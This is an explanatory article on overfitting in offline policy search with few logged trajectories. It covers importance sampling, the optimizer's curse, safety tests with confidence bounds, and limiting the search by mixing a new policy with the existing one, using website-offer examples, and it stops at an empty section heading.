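# Overfitting in offline policy search with few logged trajectories

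## Logged data, importance sampling and the safety test

Offline policy search is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm looks for a better way to make decisions using only records of past decisions. A policy is a decision rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. Because the algorithm cannot try policies out, it estimates from the records how well each would do and proposes the one with the highest estimate. When there are few records, the chosen policy is often overfitted, meaning that its high estimate comes from chance patterns in those records and it does worse on fresh data.

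People use offline methods where experiments are costly or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. Nobody can simulate patients, customers or students accurately, so an algorithm that learns by trial and error would have to experiment on real people. Learning from records of normal operation avoids that risk.

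### A website and its returning users

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes systems at the software company Adobe that show each website visitor one offer per visit. The state is a list of features describing the user at that visit, the action is the offer, and the reward is 1 if the user accepts and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the sequence of all of one user's visits. Its return is the total reward, here the number of offers the user accepted. Many applications discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at visit t by γ to the power t − 1, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the average return it would earn over the whole population of users if the site adopted it.

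The unit is the user rather than the visit because an offer can change what the user does later. Theocharous and colleagues imagine a car maker's site that immediately shows every visitor a discount. Some take it, and the rest leave. A site that first shows a good finance offer and a service deal may get fewer clicks per visit but more per user, because people come back.

The behaviour policy is the policy that chose the offers in the records. The records contain users' responses to those offers, but a new policy would often have chosen different ones.

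### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deals with this mismatch by reweighting the logged returns. Suppose the behaviour policy picks offer A or B with equal probability at every visit, and the new policy would pick A with probability 0.8. The chance that a user who visits three times sees A each time is 0.125 under the behaviour policy and 0.512 under the new one. Such users would be about four times as common under the new policy, so each of their returns gets a weight of 0.512/0.125 = 4.096. The return of a user who saw B three times gets a weight of 0.008/0.125 = 0.064.

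In general, write π(a|s) for the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and b(a|s) for the behaviour policy's probability. The importance weight of a trajectory with H steps is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₕ|sₕ)/b(aₕ|sₕ)

The estimate of the new policy's value from one trajectory is w × R, where R is the return. With n trajectories the ordinary importance-sampling estimate is the plain average:

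(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) / n

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated collections of data. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the users' responses. The response probabilities are the same under either policy and cancel in the ratio, so w equals the trajectory's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Computing w therefore requires only the action probabilities, not a model of the users. The expected value of w × R under the old policy is a sum over all trajectories of the old probability times w × R. Multiplying the old probability by w gives the new probability, so this sum equals the new policy's value.

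The argument holds only if the behaviour policy gives nonzero probability to every action that the new policy might take. If an action has zero probability under the behaviour policy, the data contain no evidence about its effects and importance sampling becomes biased, as *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) points out. If returns cannot be negative, the estimate is then no higher than the true value on average. The argument also requires that the new policy not depend on the data, and policy search violates this condition.

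Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, set the ordinary estimate beside a self-normalised one, usually known as weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights:

(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The self-normalised estimate is biased for any finite number of trajectories, even when the policy is fixed in advance. Brunskill (2019) gives the extreme case of a single trajectory in the course slides *Lecture 15*. The weight cancels and the estimate is just the return R, so its average is the value of the behaviour policy, whatever the new policy is. The bias shrinks as data accumulate, and the estimate is steadier than the ordinary average. Precup and colleagues explain that a very large weight distorts the ordinary average, but in the self-normalised form it also enlarges the denominator. The self-normalised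 estimate is a weighted average of the returns in the data, so it always stays within their range.

### How weights grow with the length of a trajectory

If each user visits ten times and the new policy is deterministic, always picking the same offer in a given state, the same fair coin matches the policy's choice with probability 1/2 at each visit and 1/1024 at all ten. A trajectory that matches at every visit has weight 2^10 = 1024. Every other trajectory has weight zero, even if it differs at only one visit.

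Suppose the site has 100 such trajectories, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With 91% probability, none of them matches, so the ordinary estimate is 0 and the self-normalised one is 0/0, which is undefined. If exactly one matches and its return is 0.5, the ordinary estimate is 1024 × 0.5 / 100 = 5.12, five times the largest possible return. The self-normalised estimate is a plausible 0.5, but it is based on one user. The ordinary estimate is still unbiased, because rare, very high values balance the frequent zeros, but it is almost never close to the truth in any one data set of this size.

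Jiang and Xie call the general problem the curse of horizon. If no single-step ratio exceeds C, then the weight of an H-step trajectory can reach C to the power H, and they bound the error of the ordinary estimate by a constant times

V × √( Cᴴ/n × log(1/δ) )

where V is the largest possible return and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With C = 2, the factor Cᴴ is 1,024 for ten steps and about a million for twenty. With C = 1.1, it is only 2.6 for ten steps, so policies close to the behaviour policy remain cheap to evaluate. Jiang and Xie also show how wasteful the method can be. In a problem with one state and two actions, a modest data set shows well enough what each action earns, and yet importance sampling needs exponentially many trajectories, because it ignores states and treats every sequence of actions as a separate case.

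Changing the estimator does not remove the difficulty. A per-decision variant weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point. Theocharous and colleagues credit it with lower variance, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that its variance is not always lower. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) proved in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the mean squared error of the per-decision estimator can grow at least in proportion to 2ᴴ. They also proved that self-normalised importance sampling can need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories to shrink its error by a constant factor.

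These are worst cases, but Thomas and colleagues measured something similar in a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They generated 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The mean weighted return was 0.191, but the largest weighted return in the sample was about 316, and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. With a tail this long, most small samples have an average that is too low, and a few have one that is far too high.

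### The best of many estimates

A search computes such an estimate for many policies and keeps the policy with the highest one. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the selected policy's estimate is too high on average. If P is the policy with the highest true value, the selected policy's estimate is at least as high as P's estimate. P's estimate equals P's true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the selected policy's true value. The average overestimate is greater than zero whenever chance affects which policy is selected. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). The optimism gap is the selected policy's estimate minus its true value.

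The gap is easy to calculate in an idealised case where all the policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error). The winner is then the policy with the largest error. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing this quantity, gives the average largest error as 1.54 standard errors among 10 policies and 2.51 among 100. Among 1,000 policies, it is about 3.2.

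Suppose 1,000 policies each have a true value of 0.20, and 100 trajectories give each estimate a standard error of 0.05. The highest estimate will average about 0.36, nearly double the true value. With 10,000 trajectories, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the highest estimate to about 0.216. The number of policies affects this gap much less than the amount of data does. Going from 100 policies to 1,000 adds only 0.7 standard errors to the gap, while cutting the data to a quarter doubles it.

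Bailey, Borwein and colleagues applied the same calculation in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) to investment strategies that analysts select by simulating them on past prices. They give √(2 ln N) as an upper limit on the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. They calculate that an analyst with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent strategies, because beyond that the best is almost sure to show a yearly Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) of 1, even if all are worthless.

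Real searches depart from the idealised case in several ways. If some policies really are better, skill decides more of the contest and luck less. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose estimates have a standard error of 1. The expected gap is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they lie one standard error apart and 0.07 when they lie three apart. (The original article had put the middle figure at only 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

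The errors are also not independent. A policy search scores all its policies on the same trajectories, and two policies that choose nearly the same actions give those trajectories nearly the same weights, so their errors are correlated. A thousand similar policies may amount to only a few dozen independent ones. For this reason, Bailey and colleagues call their figures conservative and suggest estimating the effective number of independent trials statistically. The correlation also explains why the gap can be finite even when a search covers infinitely many policies. On the other hand, weighted returns have much longer upper tails than the normal distribution, and the standard error differs from policy to policy. The policies furthest from the behaviour policy tend to have the noisiest estimates, which makes them more likely to score very high by chance. The figures of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 are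 therefore best taken as a rough indication of scale.

### The lower confidence bound and the split

A point estimate is not enough to decide whether to deploy a policy. A lower confidence bound is computed from the data and lies at or below the policy's true value with a chosen probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, a valid method produces a bound above the true value in at most 5% of data sets. A policy passes the safety test if its bound reaches a required level, often the value of the behaviour policy. Otherwise the site keeps its old policy.

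A common bound comes from Student's t-test. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the weighted returns wᵢRᵢ, X̄ their mean and s their standard deviation. The bound is

X̄ − t × s/√n

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 80 trajectories, t is 1.66 and the bound is 0.30 − 0.093 = 0.207. With 20 trajectories and the same mean and standard deviation, it drops to 0.107. A policy that has to reach 0.20 passes in one case and fails in the other, on the same average score.

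The formula assumes that the mean of the weighted returns is roughly normal, which is reasonable for large samples but doubtful for small ones with long tails. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tested the formula on samples from a gamma distribution with a similarly long upper tail. The 95% bound was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew to 2,000. The ten-visit example suggests why the bound tends to be cautious. One matching trajectory in 100 gave a mean of 5.12, but it also increased the standard deviation, which put the bound at about −3.4. Thomas and colleagues warn that the error rate can still exceed δ for some distributions.

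Some bounds don't assume normality, but the simplest are useless here because they depend on the largest possible weighted return. On the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot be negative. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues derived a bound that cuts off the upper tail, and it gave a lower bound of 0.154 on the same trajectories.

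Each such bound, with or without the assumption, holds for a single policy chosen without using the data. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* with a search over two policies. If an algorithm tests both on the same data and returns one that passes, it errs whenever either test errs, so its error rate can reach 2δ if each test has error rate δ. If 100 unacceptable policies are tested independently and each test is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one policy passes is 99.4%.

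The remedy is to divide the trajectories into candidate data and safety data before the search begins. The algorithm uses the candidate data to choose a single candidate policy, then uses the safety data once to test it. Because the choice does not depend on the safety data, the candidate policy can be treated as fixed in advance when it is tested. The ordinary importance-sampling estimate from the safety data is therefore unbiased again, and the bound regains its stated error rate if its own assumptions hold. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same separation for policies learned from a predictive model. The optimiser has no access to the test outcomes, which are reweighted to evaluate the policy. However, splitting removes only the optimism that comes from random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026)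 shows that if the evaluation relies on a biased predictive model, the bias remains after the split. Importance sampling with correctly recorded probabilities avoids this bias because it uses no such model.

The split protects the site from a bad policy, but the search still picks the policy with the highest score on the candidate data, and it now has fewer trajectories to work with. If the candidate data are the 100 trajectories that gave a standard error of 0.05, the best-scoring of the 1,000 policies worth 0.20 each will score about 0.36. If the safety test requires a value of 0.20 and its bound errs at the nominal 5% rate, that policy has a 5% chance of passing. Thomas and colleagues found that, with few trajectories, the search in their 2015 algorithm tended to choose policies that were predicted to pass easily but then failed.

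## The 2015 algorithm whose candidates failed their own safety test

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* suits a company that has a working policy and will replace it only on good evidence. The company supplies its logged trajectories, together with the probabilities that the behaviour policy gave to the logged actions. It also chooses the level that a new policy must reach and the error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found", in which case the company keeps the policy it has. As Thomas and colleagues describe it, a run has four steps:

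1. Put one fifth of the trajectories into the candidate data and four fifths into the safety data.
2. Search for a single candidate policy, using only the candidate data.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value, using only the safety data.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required level. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

A large safety set tightens the bound but leaves little data for the search. If a site has records of 100 users, the algorithm searches on 20 of them and keeps 80 for the safety test. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same algorithm, calls this split a heuristic and asks whether another would work better. *Safety Test*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial on a later relative of the algorithm, uses 40% of the data for the search and 60% for the safety test, and calls that choice arbitrary.

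Thomas first tried a simpler version that searched and tested on the same trajectories. In preliminary experiments it returned bad policies much more often than δ allows. The thesis also mentions that one could test several candidates on the safety data, each at a stricter error rate. Ten candidates at 0.5% each would keep the total error rate at 5%. But for 80 safety trajectories the t quantile would rise from 1.66 to 2.64, so each candidate's margin would be 59% wider.

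### The search objective

The simplest search would take the policy with the highest estimated value. Thomas objects that the policies with the highest estimates do not always have the highest lower bounds, and the company will use only a policy whose bound is high enough. The search therefore tries to forecast the safety test. It gives each policy π the score

score(π) = V̂(π) if L̂(π) ≥ ρ

score(π) = L̂(π) if L̂(π) < ρ

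Here ρ is the required level and V̂(π) is the self-normalised estimate of the policy's value. L̂(π) is a prediction, from the candidate data, of the safety test's lower bound. Both the prediction and the actual bound are computed from the ordinary weighted returns wR.

Until a policy's predicted bound L̂ reaches ρ, the search favours policies with higher predicted bounds. Once L̂ reaches ρ, the score depends only on the estimated value. A policy whose predicted bound barely exceeds ρ therefore beats one with a comfortable margin if its estimated value is slightly higher.

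Thomas and colleagues ran the search with CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser that samples batches of policy parameters, scores them and moves its sampling towards the best.

### Predicting the bound for a larger test set

The search has n trajectories and must guess what bound the test will compute from m others. In the version that uses Student's t, the prediction is

L̂ = X̄ − t × s/√m

where X̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n weighted returns in the candidate data, and t is the 1 − δ quantile with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The only change from an ordinary t bound is that m replaces n. Since the safety data contain four times as many trajectories, the predicted margin is slightly less than half of what the candidate data would give on their own.

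For a policy fixed in advance, this is a reasonable guess at the typical result, because the safety data should have about the same mean and spread, and a larger sample gives a narrower margin. However, Thomas and colleagues point out that when m differs from n, the result is an estimate of a future bound, not a confidence bound.

The formula also ignores the uncertainty in X̄, the mean of the 20 candidate trajectories. The margin s/√m covers only the variation in the mean of the 80 safety trajectories, which is half as large. Even for a fixed policy, the difference between the two means has a standard error of s × √(1/20 + 1/80), which is 2.2 times s/√80. The search makes the prediction worse by favouring policies whose X̄ is too high. The later version in UMass' *Candidate Selection* doubles the predicted margin.

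### Cold starts

Thomas and colleagues report that this search works well when data are abundant. The overfitted candidates described earlier tend to appear when there are few trajectories, as in a cold start. The paper does not report how often this happened. As a remedy, it proposes using cross-validation to decide how far the candidate may move from the existing policy. In the thesis, Thomas still lists how to choose the candidate as an open problem, because preliminary tests suggested that the candidate was often predicted to pass the safety test but then failed it.

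Theocharous and colleagues repeat the warning about overfitting in their 2020 review of Adobe's systems, and their account of those systems explains why the problem is common. During a cold start, a recommendation system has little or no record of its own recommendations. Before a site begins making recommendations, it may have plenty of data on which pages and products people viewed, but those data include no recommendations, so there are no action probabilities from which to compute importance weights. Adobe therefore modeled how users behave without recommendations, assumed several possible strengths for the influence of recommendations, and learned the right one by interacting with users.

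A busy website can also have few useful trajectories. Theocharous and colleagues had data from about 200,000 visits to one bank's site during a month-long campaign with seven offers. They validated and tested new policies on only the 20,000 or so visits in which a random strategy had chosen the offers. Only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, so the data held little information about how one offer affects a user's later behaviour.

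Clicks are also rare. In a simulator that Adobe built from a large company's data, the algorithm chooses between two classes of advertisement over 20 visits. If it chooses at random, users click on about 0.38% of visits. If visits were independent, about 93% of trajectories would contain no click. Among 20 candidate trajectories, one or two would contain a click, and the search would have to score every policy by the weight that policy gives those one or two users.

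Old records can also lose relevance. On a hotel and entertainment company's website, the estimated click rate of one new policy fell from 10% to almost zero within days and later recovered. Retailers also change their offers, and a new offer has no history. An established system may therefore have few trajectories that describe current conditions.

### A policy that copies one lucky user

In this example, a candidate can be predicted to pass the safety test even though it is no better than the behaviour policy. Suppose 100 users each visit a site ten times, and at every visit the behaviour policy shows offer A or B with equal probability. Each user's return is 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin flip that is independent of the offers. Every policy therefore has an expected return of exactly 0.5, which is also the required level. The algorithm puts 20 users in the candidate data and 80 in the safety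 data.

Suppose one of the candidate users with a return of 1 saw the offers A, B, B, A, A, A, B, A, B, B. A policy that shows every user exactly this sequence gives that user a weight of 1024, as in the earlier ten-visit example. There is a 98% probability that none of the other 19 users saw the same ten offers, in which case they all get a weight of zero.

The self-normalised estimate is 1024 × 1 / 1024 = 1, the highest possible. The ordinary estimate is 1024/20 = 51.2, although no policy can be worth more than 1. The standard deviation of the 20 weighted returns is 229.0, and the t quantile for 80 trajectories is 1.664. The predicted bound is therefore

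51.2 − 1.664 × 229.0/√80 = 51.2 − 42.6 = 8.6

This is far above the required 0.5, so the policy's score is its estimated value of 1. If ten of the 20 users in the same data have a return of 1, the behaviour policy's estimated value is 0.5, which is correct, but its predicted bound is 0.40. That bound is below 0.5, so the behaviour policy's score is 0.40. The search therefore ranks the copied sequence far above the behaviour policy, even though the two are equally good.

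The probability that none of the 80 users in the safety data saw the copied sequence is (1023/1024)^80, or about 92%. In that case, all the weighted returns are zero, and so is the bound. A match with a user whose return is 0 also leaves the bound at zero. The table shows the prediction and what happens with different numbers of matching users whose return is 1.

| Data behind the calculation | Mean weighted return | Standard deviation | Trajectories in the margin | 95% t bound |
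|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate data, predicting the test | 51.2 | 229.0 | 80 | 8.6 |
| Candidate data, using their own size | 51.2 | 229.0 | 20 | −37.3 |
| Safety data, no winning match | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Safety data, one winning match | 12.8 | 114.5 | 80 | −8.5 |
| Safety data, two winning matches | 25.6 | 160.9 | 80 | −4.3 |
| Safety data, three winning matches | 38.4 | 195.8 | 80 | 2.0 |

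The first two rows use the same 20 users, and their difference comes almost entirely from the square root. When only one weighted return in a sample is above zero, the sample's mean equals its standard error s/√n, here 51.2. The t quantile is greater than 1, so an ordinary 95% bound from a single match must be negative, whatever the weight. Dividing by √80 instead of √20 halves the standard error to 25.6, which makes the prediction positive. The formula in effect assumes that the safety data will contain four more winning matches like this one, but the expected number among the 80 users is 0.04. The policy needs three to pass, which happens about once in 100,000 runs.

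In practice, the policy class limits what the search can copy. Thomas and colleagues used policies whose action probabilities vary with the state through a fixed set of features, and such a class may not contain a policy that reproduces a given sequence. But detailed user features can make the problem worse. Adobe's simulator describes each user by 31 numbers, and a sufficiently flexible policy could use them to tell the 20 candidate users apart and copy several winners at once. With three copied winners, the bound from the candidate data is positive even with √20 in the margin, so correcting the sample size alone would no longer rule out the candidate. A new user would still have only a 1/1024 chance of matching the policy's ten choices.

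The choice of bound also matters, because the paper's most cautious bound, which caps large weighted returns, would predict failure for the policy that copies one user.

### Two reasons for failing the test

A candidate can fail the safety test because the search overestimated its performance. An accurate estimate would have shown that it was not worth testing.

A good candidate can also fail because there are too few safety data to prove it is good. Suppose a policy has a true value of 0.6, the required level is 0.5, and the policy's weighted returns have a standard deviation of 1. With 80 safety trajectories the margin is 0.19, so the bound averages 0.41 and the policy usually fails. The average bound reaches 0.5 at about 270 trajectories, but even then the policy passes only about half the time. For a four-in-five chance of passing, it needs about 620. Even a search that chose this policy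 every time would usually end in "No Solution Found" on a small data set. A tutorial from UMass explains that the later algorithm returns nothing when it has little data because it does not have enough statistical confidence in any solution.

The copied sequence would fail for either reason. It is worth 0.5, not 1. Even if showing those ten offers guaranteed a return of 1, the sequence would almost never pass the test, because three of the 80 safety users would have to match it by chance, which happens about once in 14,000 runs.

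This also makes it hard to tell afterwards why a candidate failed. For a policy close to the behaviour policy, the company can compare the mean weighted return in the two data sets. A large drop suggests that the search overestimated the policy's return, while similar means and a wide margin suggest too little data. For a policy as far from the behaviour policy as the copied sequence, the mean in the safety data is usually zero however good the policy is.

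The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* points out that correcting an inflated estimate gives the company a more accurate figure for the chosen policy but does not find a policy that is more likely to pass. The paper's method, like the 2015 algorithm, accounts for the coming test during the search. A policy that differs greatly from the behaviour policy gives little weight to most of the test data, which reduces its effective sample size (the number of equally weighted trajectories that would carry as much information). Under somewhat pathological conditions, adding people to the data can make the policy with the highest expected value harder to distinguish from the behaviour policy.

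Changing the split eases one problem but worsens the other. If the company in the example moved from 20 and 80 trajectories to 40 and 60, the standard errors in the search would shrink by 29%, but the margin in the safety test would grow by about 16%.

### What the test protects and what overfitting costs

In the thesis, Thomas calls a policy bad if its value is below the required level, and an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a bad policy is at most δ. The 2015 algorithm is safe in this sense no matter how badly its search overfits, because the search doesn't use the safety data.

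The guarantee for the t version relies on approximate normality, so Thomas and colleagues call that version "semi-safe". The guarantees for all versions also assume that future users will respond as the logged users did, which the hotel data put in doubt.

The guarantee also limits only how often the algorithm returns a bad policy. An algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found" is therefore safe, and a policy returned with δ = 0.05 is not necessarily good with 95% probability. Thomas gives the example of a required level that no policy can reach. An algorithm that returns some policy in 5% of runs is then safe by the definition, even though every policy it returns is bad.

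Overfitting can produce a milder version of this. Suppose that in 100 runs the search submits 99 bad candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing, and one good candidate with a 50% chance. On average, about five bad policies and 0.5 good ones pass, so about nine in ten returned policies are bad. The algorithm still meets its guarantee, because it returns a bad policy in only about 5% of runs. With a better search, most of the policies that pass the same test would be good. In practice, however, few bad candidates would have the full 5% chance, because a policy far below the required level is usually less likely to pass than one just below it.

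Thomas later renamed the method "safe policy improvement", because the original name wrongly implied that it guarantees an improvement with high confidence. An older method, conservative policy iteration, does give such a guarantee when the current policy is far enough from the best one, but Thomas found it needs an impractical amount of data.

The error rate δ applies to a single run. A company that gets "No Solution Found" will naturally collect more data and try again, and each attempt is another chance to accept a bad policy. The 2015 paper put the chance of at least one such mistake in k runs at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ, capped at 1. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 50% for ten runs and 100% for twenty, which guarantees nothing. If the runs were independent, the limit would be slightly lower,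 at 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 40% for ten runs. The runs aren't independent because they share candidate data, and Thomas left open whether the lower limit holds anyway.

Later work measures safety and usefulness separately. The documentation of the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for such algorithms, defines the solution rate as the probability that the algorithm returns a solution, and the failure rate as the probability that it returns an unsafe one. The safety test limits the failure rate, while overfitting in the search lowers the solution rate.

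*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar separation in testing two versions of the 2015 algorithm on synthetic data with one treatment decision per person. It recorded how often each method returned a policy worse than the existing one and how often it returned a better one. With 500 records or fewer, the best performer was a search that simply maximised the estimated value and then tested its choice on separate data. Predicting the bound during the search therefore gave the 2015 algorithm no advantage at the sample sizes where it should have mattered most. With 1,000 records or more, a new method that keeps the existing policy for people about whom the data are unclear found improvements most often. Each weight in these experiments came from a single decision and could not multiply over ten visits, so the results provide little evidence about the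 extreme weights in the copied-sequence example.

Overfitting can make the company miss an improvement. The candidate data may well contain evidence for a modest change that 80 safety trajectories could confirm. But the algorithm submits only one policy per run, so if the search has chosen a lucky sequence, the modest change is not tested.

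## Keeping the search close to the behaviour policy

If a search may consider only modest changes, it cannot submit an extreme one. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose limiting the search to mixtures of a new policy π and the policy π₀ that the company already uses:

μ(a|s) = α × π(a|s) + (1 − α) × π₀(a|s)

The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1. When α is 0, the mixture is the existing policy, and when α is 1, the search is unrestricted. Suppose the existing policy shows an offer with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5. The mixture then shows the offer with a probability between 0.2, if π never shows it, and 0.7, if π always does.

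The idea comes from regression, where analysts often guard against overfitting by penalising large coefficients, which pulls the model towards zero. Here the search is kept close to the existing policy instead. Thomas and colleagues chose a hard limit over a penalty because α is then easy to interpret as the largest fraction of the way that any action probability can move towards 0 or 1.

### How mixing limits the weights

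If π₀ generated the data, the importance ratio at each step is

1 − α + α × π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)

With two equally likely offers, this ratio is at most 1 + α. Over ten visits, the largest possible weight is 1024 without a limit, about 58 (1.5¹⁰) at α = 0.5, and about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) at α = 0.1. The ratio cannot fall below 1 − α, so every user keeps some weight. For a fixed sequence of offers, 20 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 18 at α = 0.1 but only about 2 at α = 0.5.

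The same α can be strict on one site and loose on another. With seven equally likely offers, α = 0.5 allows a ratio of 4 per visit, or a weight of more than a million over ten visits. Even α = 0.1 allows a weight of about 110 over ten visits. If π₀ did not generate the data, as can happen when the records come from several policies, α sets no such limit on the weights. Thomas suggests that π₀ could then be a policy that picks all actions with equal probability.

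The limit has to be tight to stop the search from copying one lucky user, as in the earlier example with 20 candidate users and a required level of 0.5. Suppose the other 19 users' weights average 1, which is their expected value. At α = 0.5, the copied sequence has an estimated value of 0.87 and a predicted bound of about 0.9, so it is predicted to pass. At α = 0.1, the estimated value is 0.54 and the predicted bound is about 0.45, so it is predicted to fail. But the search can reach a higher predicted bound if, at each visit, it favours the offer that most of the ten successful users saw. At α = 0.1, this raises the predicted bound to about 0.50, although the policy's true value is still only 0.5.

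### Choosing α by cross-validation

Since the right α depends on the problem and on the amount of data, Thomas and colleagues choose it by k-fold cross-validation. This standard technique fits a model to most of the data, scores it on the rest, and rotates until every part has served once for scoring. The procedure for scoring one value of α uses only the candidate data:

1. Divide the candidate data into k folds of about equal size.
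2. Set a running total to zero.
3. Leave out one fold and pool the others.
4. Search for the π whose mixture with π₀ scores highest on the pooled data, using the same score as before.
5. Compute that mixture's score on the fold left out, still predicting the bound for the full safety set, and add it to the total.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every fold, then divide the total by k.

A second procedure uses these scores to produce the candidate:

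1. Find the α with the highest cross-validation score.
2. With that α, search again for the best π, now using all the candidate data.
3. Submit the mixture, not π itself, to the safety test.

The number of folds k is 20 or half the number of candidate trajectories, whichever is smaller. This makes the method slow, since trying ten values of α with 20 folds takes 200 policy searches before the final one.

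Cross-validation can detect a copied sequence because the sequence was chosen without data from the held-out users. At α = 1, those users will almost certainly not have seen all ten offers, so their weights and the score are zero. At α = 0.5, a user who matches the sequence on five of the ten visits gets a weight of 0.24, so most folds still score poorly. At α = 0.1, the weights stay near 1 and the score is close to that of the existing policy.

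The weakness is that the folds are small, with 20 candidate users split into ten folds of two. Because the algorithm uses only a fifth of the data for the search, the folds stay this small until the company has more than 200 logged trajectories. For a fold of two and a safety set of 80, the t version predicts a bound equal to the average of the two weighted returns minus 0.13 times their difference. If returns are 1 or 0 with equal probability, the existing policy scores 1 on a fold with two successes, 0.37 on a fold with one, and 0 on a fold with none. The average over ten folds has a standard error of 0.11, which is larger than many improvements worth finding. Comparisons between values of α are less noisy because they all use the same folds.

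Rare rewards make α harder to choose. In Adobe's advertising simulator, about 93% of trajectories contain no click, so about 86% of two-user folds would contain none either and would score zero for every α. With 20 candidate users, the choice of α would depend on the one or two folds that contain a click.

Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) found a similar sensitivity when choosing between learning algorithms. In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, they trained six combinations of algorithm and settings on 1,000 trajectories from a simulator of sepsis treatment. Both the estimated and the true values of the resulting policies varied widely with how the data were split. If good outcomes are rare, a single split can leave one side with none, leaving the algorithm with nothing to learn from or no way to recognise a good policy. Nie and colleagues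 also point out that leaving out one trajectory at a time fails with self-normalised importance sampling, because a single trajectory's weight cancels. The 2015 algorithm's folds of two only partly avoid this, because if both users have the same return, the weights still cancel in the estimated value and affect the score only through the predicted bound.

Nie and colleagues recommend randomly splitting the data into two halves many times, averaging the results, and then retraining on all the data. With 20 candidate users, each α would be scored on ten users at a time instead of two. They did not apply the method to mixing weights, but the larger scoring sets should help there too. Repeated splitting removes only the effect of how the users happen to be divided, because every split still draws on the same 20 users, who may be unrepresentative.

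*Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) shows a way to cross-validate with reweighted logs, contrary to the common belief that this is not feasible. But the method selects an estimator for evaluating a given policy. Choosing α is harder in one respect, because a search has already fitted each α's policy to most of the data.

### What a small α costs

A low α also rules out good policies. Suppose users click on offer A on 60% of the visits when it is shown and on offer B on 40%, and the existing policy shows each offer half the time. The return is the share of a user's visits that end in a click, so the existing policy has an expected return of 0.50 and always showing A has an expected return of 0.60. The table gives the number of safety trajectories needed for the average 95% bound to reach 0.50, using a normal approximation. With that many trajectories, the candidate passes about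 half the time.

| α | Value of the mixture | Largest weight over ten visits | Trajectories needed, one visit per user | Trajectories needed, ten visits per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 2.6 | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 6.2 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 58 | 460 | 3,300 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1,024 | 230 | 106,000 |

When each user visits once, staying close to the existing policy makes an improvement harder to confirm, because the gain shrinks faster than the noise. With ten visits per user, the unrestricted policy's importance weights vary so much that a mixture with α around 0.2 is far easier to confirm. Even that mixture needs 1,300 safety trajectories, and a company with 100 logged users has only 80. Mixing can keep the search from choosing a sequence that did well by luck, but the modest policy it chooses instead may fail the safety test for lack of data.

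Theocharous and colleagues observed the same trade-off on a bank's website with 12 offers. Their new policies showed the preferred offer most of the time and otherwise picked one of the others at random. More randomness made a policy worse, but it also made the policy's value easier to estimate, because the policy was closer to the random one that had generated the test data.

The loss is greatest when an improvement depends on a whole sequence of actions. Suppose only one particular series of ten offers wins a customer, and the behaviour policy chooses between two equally likely offers at each step. A policy that always shows the right series wins every customer, but a mixture at α = 0.5 completes the series for only 5.6% of users, and one at α = 0.1 for 0.25%. A single α also limits the policy equally in all states, whereas later methods base the limit on how often each action appears in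 the data.

### The batch experiments

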